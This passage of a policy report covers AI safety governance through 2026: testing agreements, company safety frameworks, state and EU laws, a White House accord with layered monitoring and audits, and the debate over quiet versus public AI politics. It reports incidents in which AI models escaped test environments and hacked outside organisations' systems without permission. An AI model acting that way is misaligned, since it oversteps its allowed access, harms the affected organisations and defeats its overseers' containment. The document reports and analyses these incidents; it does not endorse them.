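*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the number of large developers covered rose from two in 2024 to five. On 2 June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, and NIST is only consulted.

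The order is good evidence that Washington takes dangerous models seriously, but not that it has confidence in CAISI. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order does not directly mention testing, and nobody has explained whether the new access will feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. If the security agencies do their own testing, the government as a whole may learn more about frontier models while the specialists who built the original agreements learn less. "Narrowed" describes CAISI best for now, because it has more access to models than its predecessor had but a smaller mandate and less influence.

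### What the network produced

The network's work can be compared with its original plans more directly, because members wrote down both.

| Area | Plan in November 2024 | Work since the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results | Essays by members on unsettled questions in evaluation |
| Testing | Develop common methods, possibly with joint exercises | Workshops in San Diego and Seoul and demonstrations of testing tools |
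| Guidance | Agree on shared approaches, such as how to interpret test results | Eight points of consensus in February 2026 and a first guidance document in July |
| Inclusion | Bring in countries from all regions and levels of development | A principle that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures |

Before the renaming, members ran joint tests. For the San Francisco launch, they ran the same evaluations on one of Meta's models to see whether different institutes would get the same results, and in 2025 they moved on to tests in several languages and tests of AI agents. The British institute (AISI) has published two accounts since the renaming, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Both describe meetings and documents but no new joint test. The network seems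 to have moved from testing models together towards agreeing on how others should test them.

The agreed principles are sensible and uncontroversial. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. The July document, which members completed around the time they met in Seoul, gives independent evaluators more detail on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and carry out elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so a common standard is useful. The document builds on NIST guidance, so the network still relies on American work.

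Members left several questions open in February, including whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants objected that not every evaluation measures risk, and a public benchmark often doesn't. That is true of evaluation in general, but members had founded the network to understand and reduce risks, and fifteen months later they could not agree that their tests should start from a risk.

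By July, members had published essays on three of the five open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of just models, Canada's about which details evaluators should share, and France's about priorities when money and time are short. AISI lists no essay on risk models, but two of the three essays still address danger. The Canadian one discusses withholding details that could help someone misuse AI to make weapons, and the Singaporean one covers how to choose the relevant risks.

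The network counts as narrowed but not hollowed out. All ten members still belonged in July 2026, and the first detailed guidance came after the renaming. The members will next address how to evaluate AI agents, one of the more urgent technical problems in the field. But the guidance is not binding, and a member can follow all of it without telling anyone whether a particular model is safe.

### Germany and Canada

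Germany signed the Seoul statement in 2024 without an institute of its own. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to found one, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to attack German banks. The decision is the clearest case of public attention leading a government to do more of this work. The institute's name again includes "security".

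The German institute's role is undecided. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at a national AI research centre favour a remit that also covers privacy, employment, healthcare and policing. Wählisch thinks it matters more whether anyone has a duty to act when the institute finds a serious threat. Without such a duty, the German institute would have the same weakness as the British one.

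Canada's institute is still called the AI Safety Institute. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership dating from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on common security standards, hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and risks, and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They commit only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Still, the partnership counts as modestly strengthened, because it survived one change of prime minister in Canada and two in Britain and now has a longer list of tasks.

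The month before, Canada's prime minister had signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. The timing suggests that political attention helped the renewal. That attention may also explain why some of the cooperation will now take place through intelligence channels, where a government can share a finding about a dangerous model without starting an argument at home.

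### Summits, the United Nations and China

The AI summits dropped the word "safety" from their titles before the institutes dropped it from their names. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the one in Delhi a year later the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, 61 countries and blocs signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Members of the institutes' network also arranged to meet in Delhi to compare methods and agree on priorities. The summits have gained participants and subjects since Bletchley, but by the Paris meeting they had almost stopped being a place for governments to agree about dangerous models.

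The United Nations has since built a system that looks more like the one for climate change. A scientific panel of 40 members, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026. In the report, the panel warned that methods for controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. It made no policy recommendations because its leaders thought these would politicise its evidence. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network from 1976 also kept technical work separate from policy, which worked well for them.

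The panel has a three-year mandate, while the governments' meeting is mandated to convene only once more, in New York in May 2027. In consultations before the governments met, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI higher. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. In September 2025, another White House official had told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

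China signed the Bletchley declaration but does not belong to the network of institutes, and it is setting up a rival body. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The United States and China, which have the most advanced models, have no shared testing body, though they have sometimes talked. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. News organisations reported new talks on AI between the two countries in September 2026.

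Private contacts have been steadier. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that has met twelve times since October 2019. The dialogue has produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. Li argues that such contacts survived because foundations paid for them and they did not need politicians' approval. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. By Li's own account, the definitions have no route into American government standards, and the dialogue may have lasted partly because its participants never asked either government to change anything.

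### Protection or surrender

One can defend the new names as a disguise that protected the institutes' work. The Biden administration created the American institute, and President Trump, who revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, could easily have closed it. It survived under a name that included "standards" and "innovation", and signed up three more companies. The United States also stayed in the network while ordering withdrawal from 66 other international bodies in January 2026. Technical staff in ten governments still compare methods, and they will be able to do more if politicians ask them to.

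Li is optimistic about research but takes the opposite view of the names. He argues that "safety" implies a danger that countries share and "security" an advantage over rivals. His argument fits the American record better than the British one. CAISI's tests of Chinese models, its new mission and the June 2026 order all treat frontier AI largely as a matter of national strength. In Britain, the institute's most prominent work concerned the same dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, before and after the renaming.

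The defence is weakest for the network. Nobody outside the governments involved knows whether the United States would have left if the other members had kept "safety" in the network's name, and Canada, Japan and Singapore kept the word in their own institutes' names without any obvious penalty. The disagreement over risk models also suggests that more than the label changed. But the members may already have disagreed about risk models in 2024, before they tried to write anything so specific.

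Avoiding the word "safety" may also have become less necessary. The network dropped the word nine months before a Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that would make testing of the most powerful models mandatory, though Trump would have to sign it. If it became law, CAISI would be competing for the testing work with the security agencies that Trump put ahead of it in June.

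## AI companies' commitments: from voluntary pledges to law

In July 2023, a few months before the first government institutes existed, the companies that build frontier models promised the White House they would test those models for dangerous capabilities. The promise was one clause among many in a three-page document. It has since grown into a legal duty, in California and the European Union, to write and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

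### The White House pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, these were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than any then available. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best. Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

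Regulation came quickly but did not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reported, to share the results of all their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody revoked the companies' voluntary pledges.

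*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

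Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show they had tested for every kind of risk the pledge named, and only those two had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that kept its promise but published no evidence scored zero, although only one of the eight pledges was about publishing anything. There are also good reasons to keep security measures private. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights hardly develop models. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that make neither passed automatically.

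### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set up and publish systems for testing their AI models. All seven of the first White House signatories took part, along with Cohere, IBM and xAI from North America, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

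The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk, test how close its models were to it, and explain how it would keep them from crossing it. If it could not keep the risks below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company would publish a framework covering these points before the Paris summit of February 2025, and could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

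By March 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had listed twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, including a draft from xAI, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among the signatories that had not published a framework. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI on its devices.

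*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising for a new field judged by standards that older industries took decades to develop. The paper also found a more serious problem, which is that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

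Companies also revised their published policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's framework from 1.0, in September 2023, to 3.4. With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, Time magazine reported. OpenAI had similarly written in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. These companies would have lost little by stopping when they first promised to, but by 2026 a company that stopped could have lost its place in an enormous market. Downs and colleagues' theory predicts defection in such a case.

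### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a bill, SB 1047, that was much stricter than the Seoul text. It would have barred developers of the most expensive models from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

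A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, use of outside testers and protection of unreleased model weights. Protecting those weights was the worst-kept pledge of 2023. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

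SB 53 made most of the Seoul text compulsory but left out the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below the company's thresholds. A developer can now be fined for ignoring the thresholds it sets, which could not have happened under the Seoul commitments. Since the law allows lenient thresholds, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act after passing it. The version passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but kept the 72-hour deadline for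 reporting a serious incident, which is much shorter than California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reported that the state had opened registration for developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois restored the independent audit requirement that California had given up. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

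In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into a budget bill, with support from large technology companies, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead. Congress had still passed no law of its own by June 2026, when Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, complained that no federal law governed how companies build or test the most powerful systems.

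### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. It sorted uses of AI by risk, so software that screens job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter. It contained no rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for either task. Member governments began to discuss such models in the following year. They adopted their position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the details of how to regulate these models for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the models' developers.

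The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that technical agreements on AI fall apart once politicians notice them. He cites the act, which he describes as a technocratic law on a marginal issue that "almost failed" when AI became salient. In his account, AI moved from an issue of consumer markets to one of economic policy and security, so bargains struck on regulatory merits lost their value. It also began to matter in elections. As a result, decisions passed from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust what the advisers had settled.

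On 10 November 2023, talks on the EU's AI Act broke off when French, German and Italian officials refused to accept any binding rules for general-purpose models. The three governments then proposed that developers write their own codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two promising AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. President Emmanuel Macron criticised it within days, and France and Germany held back their approval until February 2024.

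The act may not have come close to failing. Blocking an EU law takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the population but were one country short. They also objected to only one chapter, which the negotiators could have weakened or dropped to save the rest. Timing was a greater danger, because Parliament was due to break up for elections in the spring, and a failure in December might have left the law to a new, less sympathetic Parliament. All 27 governments eventually approved the text, and Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46.

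The chapter on general-purpose models nearly failed, though the act as a whole probably did not come close to failing. Leicht also leaves out that the chapter owed much of its content to the same attention. Parliament wrote its version while ChatGPT was in the news every day.

The final text combined the two sides' ideas. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The code was published in July 2025, more than two months late. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the act.

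Signatories must write a framework much like the one promised in Seoul. They must also not go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, a Seoul promise that the American laws omit. Developers give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if that would help reduce the risks. In California, anyone can read the framework, except for trade secrets and security details.

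| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Who has them | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
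| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe and about $1 million in California.

The later delays affected the act's rules on high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. In May 2026 Parliament and the member governments agreed to delay most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, but European industry and the American government had also been pressing for relief. These rules were the original, quietly drafted core of the law. The rules for frontier models, which were added under public attention, kept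 their dates and are in force.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both joined in the first pledges in 2023, are not on the list.

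The accord followed several accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

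Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control. The company monitors its models, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure problems are fixed. The table compares these controls with the 2023 pledges.

| Subject | Pledges of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
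|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff and outsiders test models for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society | The company monitors capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Models that get into other systems | Test for the ability | Make sure it does not happen |
| Checks on the company | None | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
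| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings of the companies to set standards |
| Reporting | Publish capabilities, limits and test results | Report to the board committee |
| Model weights | Protect them from theft | Not in the four layers |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Offer rewards for reports | Not in the four layers |
| AI-generated images and sound | Label them | Not in the four layers |
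| Society | Study harms, and use AI on major problems | Not in the four layers |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation replaces it | Regulation may eventually make sense |

The accord covers fewer subjects than the pledges, but it includes ways to check compliance, which the pledges did not. The loss of public reporting matters most. Wang and colleagues could at least look for published evidence, and they recommended that future commitments be precise and open to public verification. An audit that goes only to a board committee is not public and is hard to compare with another company's.

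Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord creates no legal duty, but the White House set deadlines for it on 3 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The six companies agreed to have internal safety teams in place and outside auditors hired by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check against.

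### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies made more detailed arrangements that autumn, with much less ceremony. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff roughly the access its own employees have. It compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

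In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Agreements that give evaluators an employee's access are negotiated quietly, like earlier technical agreements, but they could reveal more about a company's conduct than any framework. With that access, an evaluator can see whether staff ran a test properly and what happened to the result, instead of relying on the company's account as an outsider must.

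The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, however, because the law requires banks to admit examiners, while either company could let its agreement lapse after an embarrassing report. The evaluators know this, so they have the same reason to be tactful as the British institute. Neither agreement has lasted long enough to place on the outcome scale.

### Hardened promises or existing habits

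Many of the commitments companies accepted were close to what they already did. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google published one four days before the Seoul announcement. In Wang and colleagues' data, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, but none could show that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's business better.

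AI companies fought SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, which could have kept a model off the market, and accepted later versions that mainly required documents. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing these documentation laws, from California, New York and Illinois, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that frontier developers have already adopted the White House commitments and that many of the building blocks exist. A company that already complies with the three state laws loses little if Congress copies them, and may hope to avoid a stricter law in a fourth state.

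Existing habits don't explain everything, since seven of the ten Seoul signatories that had published a framework by March 2025 had none before the summit. Most of those frameworks were weak, but SB 53 then made the larger developers among the signatories answerable for following theirs. In 2024, companies helped defeat a bill that included outside audits. Two years later, six of them accepted audits in the accord, and Illinois made audits law. Meta had refused to sign even the European code.

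Public worry about AI and evidence of its danger both grew over the same two years. After models had broken out of their test environments, executives had their own reasons to want better controls, just as central bankers did after 2008. The accidents probably explain the accord's timing better than the polls do, since few voters were choosing candidates on this issue. The state laws are better evidence that public attention mattered, because their sponsors began work before the accidents. The 99-1 vote in the Senate also suggests that hardly any politician wanted to be seen protecting AI companies from regulation.

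The duty to publish a framework and test models against it has been strengthened, but the promise to stop if the risk is unacceptable has narrowed. The European code still includes that promise but lets the developer judge whether a risk is acceptable. No American state has made it law, and Anthropic withdrew its own version in the year when public concern was highest.

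## The dispute over keeping AI safety agreements out of public view

Many people who want governments to limit frontier AI spent 2026 trying to get voters to demand those limits. Others with similar worries think this is a mistake and that specialists should settle the difficult rules before voters take much interest. Anton Leicht, who argued that technical agreements on AI fall apart once politicians notice them, has made a detailed case for working quietly. Some campaigners have replied to him directly.

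### Leicht's argument

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that voters can see little of what AI does, because its benefits are spread thinly across the economy and its worst risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, may come without warning. He expects voters to realise that AI matters without knowing quite how, so politicians will attach it to whatever people are already angry about, such as living costs, big technology companies or children's safety. From then on, he expects the fate of an AI bill to depend more on public mood than on whether the bill would work.

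Some policies can survive political attention. A coalition that wants to block a proposal only has to agree on opposing it. In 2025, artists in Nashville and people worried about AI causing human extinction opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws for different reasons, and the proposal failed. Leicht thinks treaties and rules for frontier models are different, because a slightly wrong version may be worse than nothing. For example, a clumsy rule on releasing models could lead companies to keep their best ones for internal use.

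He also thinks people now working on AI policy can delay public attention to such rules. Politicians have little stake in a subject until they raise it, and voters often start to care only afterwards. Companies and safety groups both spend money on politics, so they could coordinate to persuade candidates to talk about something else while officials look for a compromise.

When attention is unavoidable, as with job losses, he thinks specialists should give politicians better ideas in advance. For example, someone who expects a populist campaign against automation could explain to its likely leaders now that raising the corporate income tax would be as popular as taxing AI use, and would be better policy.

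Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 against building a mass movement, because supporters gather around a simple demand and treat any change to it as betrayal, whereas useful AI policy has to change with the technology. His example is a movement for limits on models trained with about 10²⁵ operations, which he thought would already be unworkable. But the European AI Act uses that threshold, and negotiators put it there without a mass movement. Rules written by specialists also go out of date, so how easily a rule can be revised matters more than whether it came from specialists or a movement.

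He also feared that a movement's wilder statements would discredit the experts, and there is some evidence for this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with a new director of public engagement after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The director later said he regretted the wording.

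### Treaties made too early

In his essay on international governance, Leicht separately claimed that agreements negotiated before the most powerful systems exist will probably fail. He expects governments to realise how important AI is at different times, and more than once. Each time, they may move it to a different policy area, give it more weight and pass decisions about it to more senior people, as he thinks happened with the European AI Act. If security officials negotiate a treaty and job losses become the urgent problem first, the talks have to start again.

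He expects agreements to come after a shock instead, when heads of government negotiate in a hurry about one narrow problem. One of his models is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more warships. Another is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, although that deal did not last.

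He therefore argues that specialists should keep proposals "in the drawer". The proposals should be short, written in the language of the ministries that would use them, and divided into parts, so that leaders at a crisis meeting could adopt one part without accepting the rest. He would also brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, so that they understand AI before they have to help. Seismologists prepared in a similar way when they designed a monitoring network long before the test-ban talks of the 1990s.

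The two claims are hard to reconcile. If every surge of public attention undoes earlier agreements, a treaty that specialists settle quietly now will not survive the next one. A crisis summit also takes place under intense public attention, so if *Seductive Salience* is right, its results should follow the public mood rather than technical merit. Leicht acknowledges this danger and cites the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined experts because voters wanted Germany punished.

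Leicht's claims fit together better if the quiet work produces drafts rather than agreements, because drafts don't bind governments. Domestic laws may also be worth passing early, because opponents would then have to pass a new law to repeal them. But Leicht includes international treaties among the things to keep out of the spotlight, and his other argument implies that treaties concluded early are the least likely to last.

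### The case for a public campaign

Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators who say they have more than 300 million subscribers, wants a much larger agreement than any now in force. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported its launch in October 2026. Its supporters call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", under which the United States, China and other major countries would slow down together, track AI chips and set up an inspectorate like the one for nuclear material.

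Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* argues that companies cannot stop alone, so governments must make them all stop, and that "governments won’t act without seeing how much the public cares". The Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A similar petition, Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), promises to give "brave lawmakers a political mandate".

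Team Human cites the ozone treaty as a precedent for a mass campaign, but the history only partly supports this, because public concern did more to bring the treaty about than to tighten it afterwards.

Campaigners also have reason to distrust private talks, since Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that companies usually do well in them. Culpepper told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*, that large majorities favour regulating AI but have not got meaningful regulation. He compared this with food hygiene in the United States, where about 200 bills failed between 1880 and 1900. Congress acted in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused a scandal about meatpacking plants.

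A recent case fits this view. In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models and then did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy. The example is extreme because the framework was kept secret, not just overlooked, but people who were not at the meeting understandably assumed that the large companies had done well.

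Leicht replies that AI safety advocates, unlike poor campaigners fighting a tobacco industry, have money, good ideas and access to officials, so they can bargain with companies without public pressure. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) supports his claim about money. The industry's main campaign fund started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while safety groups had become major spenders.

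However, his strategy partly depends on the campaigners he criticises. He tells companies to accept a reasonable compromise now because populists will impose something worse later. Companies will believe that only if the populists look capable of winning.

Public pressure may also help an agreement after it has passed. An article in Transformer argues that years of closed-door work by safety experts made the public distrust them and left a gap that lobbyists and populists filled. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, says in the article that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups who turn up will shape the result. In 2018, organised opponents of the migration compact shaped its outcome in this way.

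### The Sanders bills

The clearest test of these arguments so far involves Senator Bernie Sanders. In February 2026, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping AI development. A month later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards.

Their supporters had the mixed motives that Leicht predicts. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, mentions both "the safety of humanity" and "billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) puts electricity costs in its title. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez began with sexual deepfakes and surveillance by immigration officers when she introduced the House version in June, according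 to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Motives also varied within Team Human, where one creator signed because AI models had escaped a test and hacked a company, and another signed to protect the environment.

The bill was also imprecise. It would have stopped construction until Congress passed a second law that nobody had written. Leicht called the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and gave it practically no chance of passing.

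His critics answer that advocates can improve such proposals by joining in. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to another of his essays, argues that an anti-AI movement is forming whatever safety experts do, so the experts should try to steer it. Leicht had predicted that a popular pause would leave out important safety measures such as export controls. A reader commenting on the reply pointed out that the March bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht still doubts that safety advocates have enough influence to get a pause that covers other countries, because most people who dislike AI would be satisfied with an American one.

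In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a second bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require approval before anyone could deploy one. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. In six months, the proposal had moved closer to the safety experts' main concern, whereas Leicht expected a movement to drift away from it.

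It had not become much more precise. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, a test that a regulator would struggle to apply to a model that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. So far the episode suggests that specialists can influence what a popular campaign asks for, but it provides little evidence about whether they can control the details.

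### Acting first and being judged later

Leicht accepts that his plan would delay the public's say over AI and writes that this troubles him too. He argues that elected officials in a republic may try to solve a problem during their term, and voters can then judge their record. He wants to give officials until at least the next presidential election.

This is how representative government ordinarily works, and it is a good defence of a law that Congress passes while few people are watching. But voters are supposed to do the judging in elections, so it is a poor defence of paying to keep the subject out of them. Voters also need a record they can read, and the White House framework has not been published.

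For some decisions, a later judgement may come too late. Team Human supports a ban on building AI smarter than people until scientists agree that it is safe and the public agrees to go ahead. In its view, public consent is part of what makes the decision acceptable, not just a way to win votes in Congress. But urgency can also support Leicht's position, since officials who believe the danger is close may not have time to wait for a movement to grow.

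Governments could instead consult a randomly chosen assembly of citizens. *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that this approach is based on an idea of disinterested individuals exchanging reasons and neglects how actual publics work. It adds that President Macron's assemblies in France appear to have failed. The citizens who reviewed DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did better, but their question was narrow and the city council was ready to act on their answer.

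### Quiet drafting and an open vote

A middle course would let specialists draft an agreement in private and then put the finished text to a public vote. Culpepper comes closest to this position. He told Gultasli that outrage alone does not produce laws, and that reform also needs people who have worked on it for years and are ready to act when a scandal makes voters care. One of his examples is Max Schrems, an Austrian activist who used corporate scandals to press for privacy rules.

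Leicht partly agrees with Culpepper, since he would also wait for a crisis before using proposals prepared in advance. But he would let leaders choose among them and voters react afterwards, whereas Culpepper wants voters to be pressing for the reform when politicians decide.

An open vote gives opponents a date to organise around, and a treaty may fail in the US Senate. But politicians who vote for an agreement have a public reason to defend it. People who expect to lose the vote will prefer another way to adopt the agreement.

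### Facts the two sides dispute

Much of the argument is about values, but some of it depends on claims that evidence could settle.

| Question | Leicht | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|
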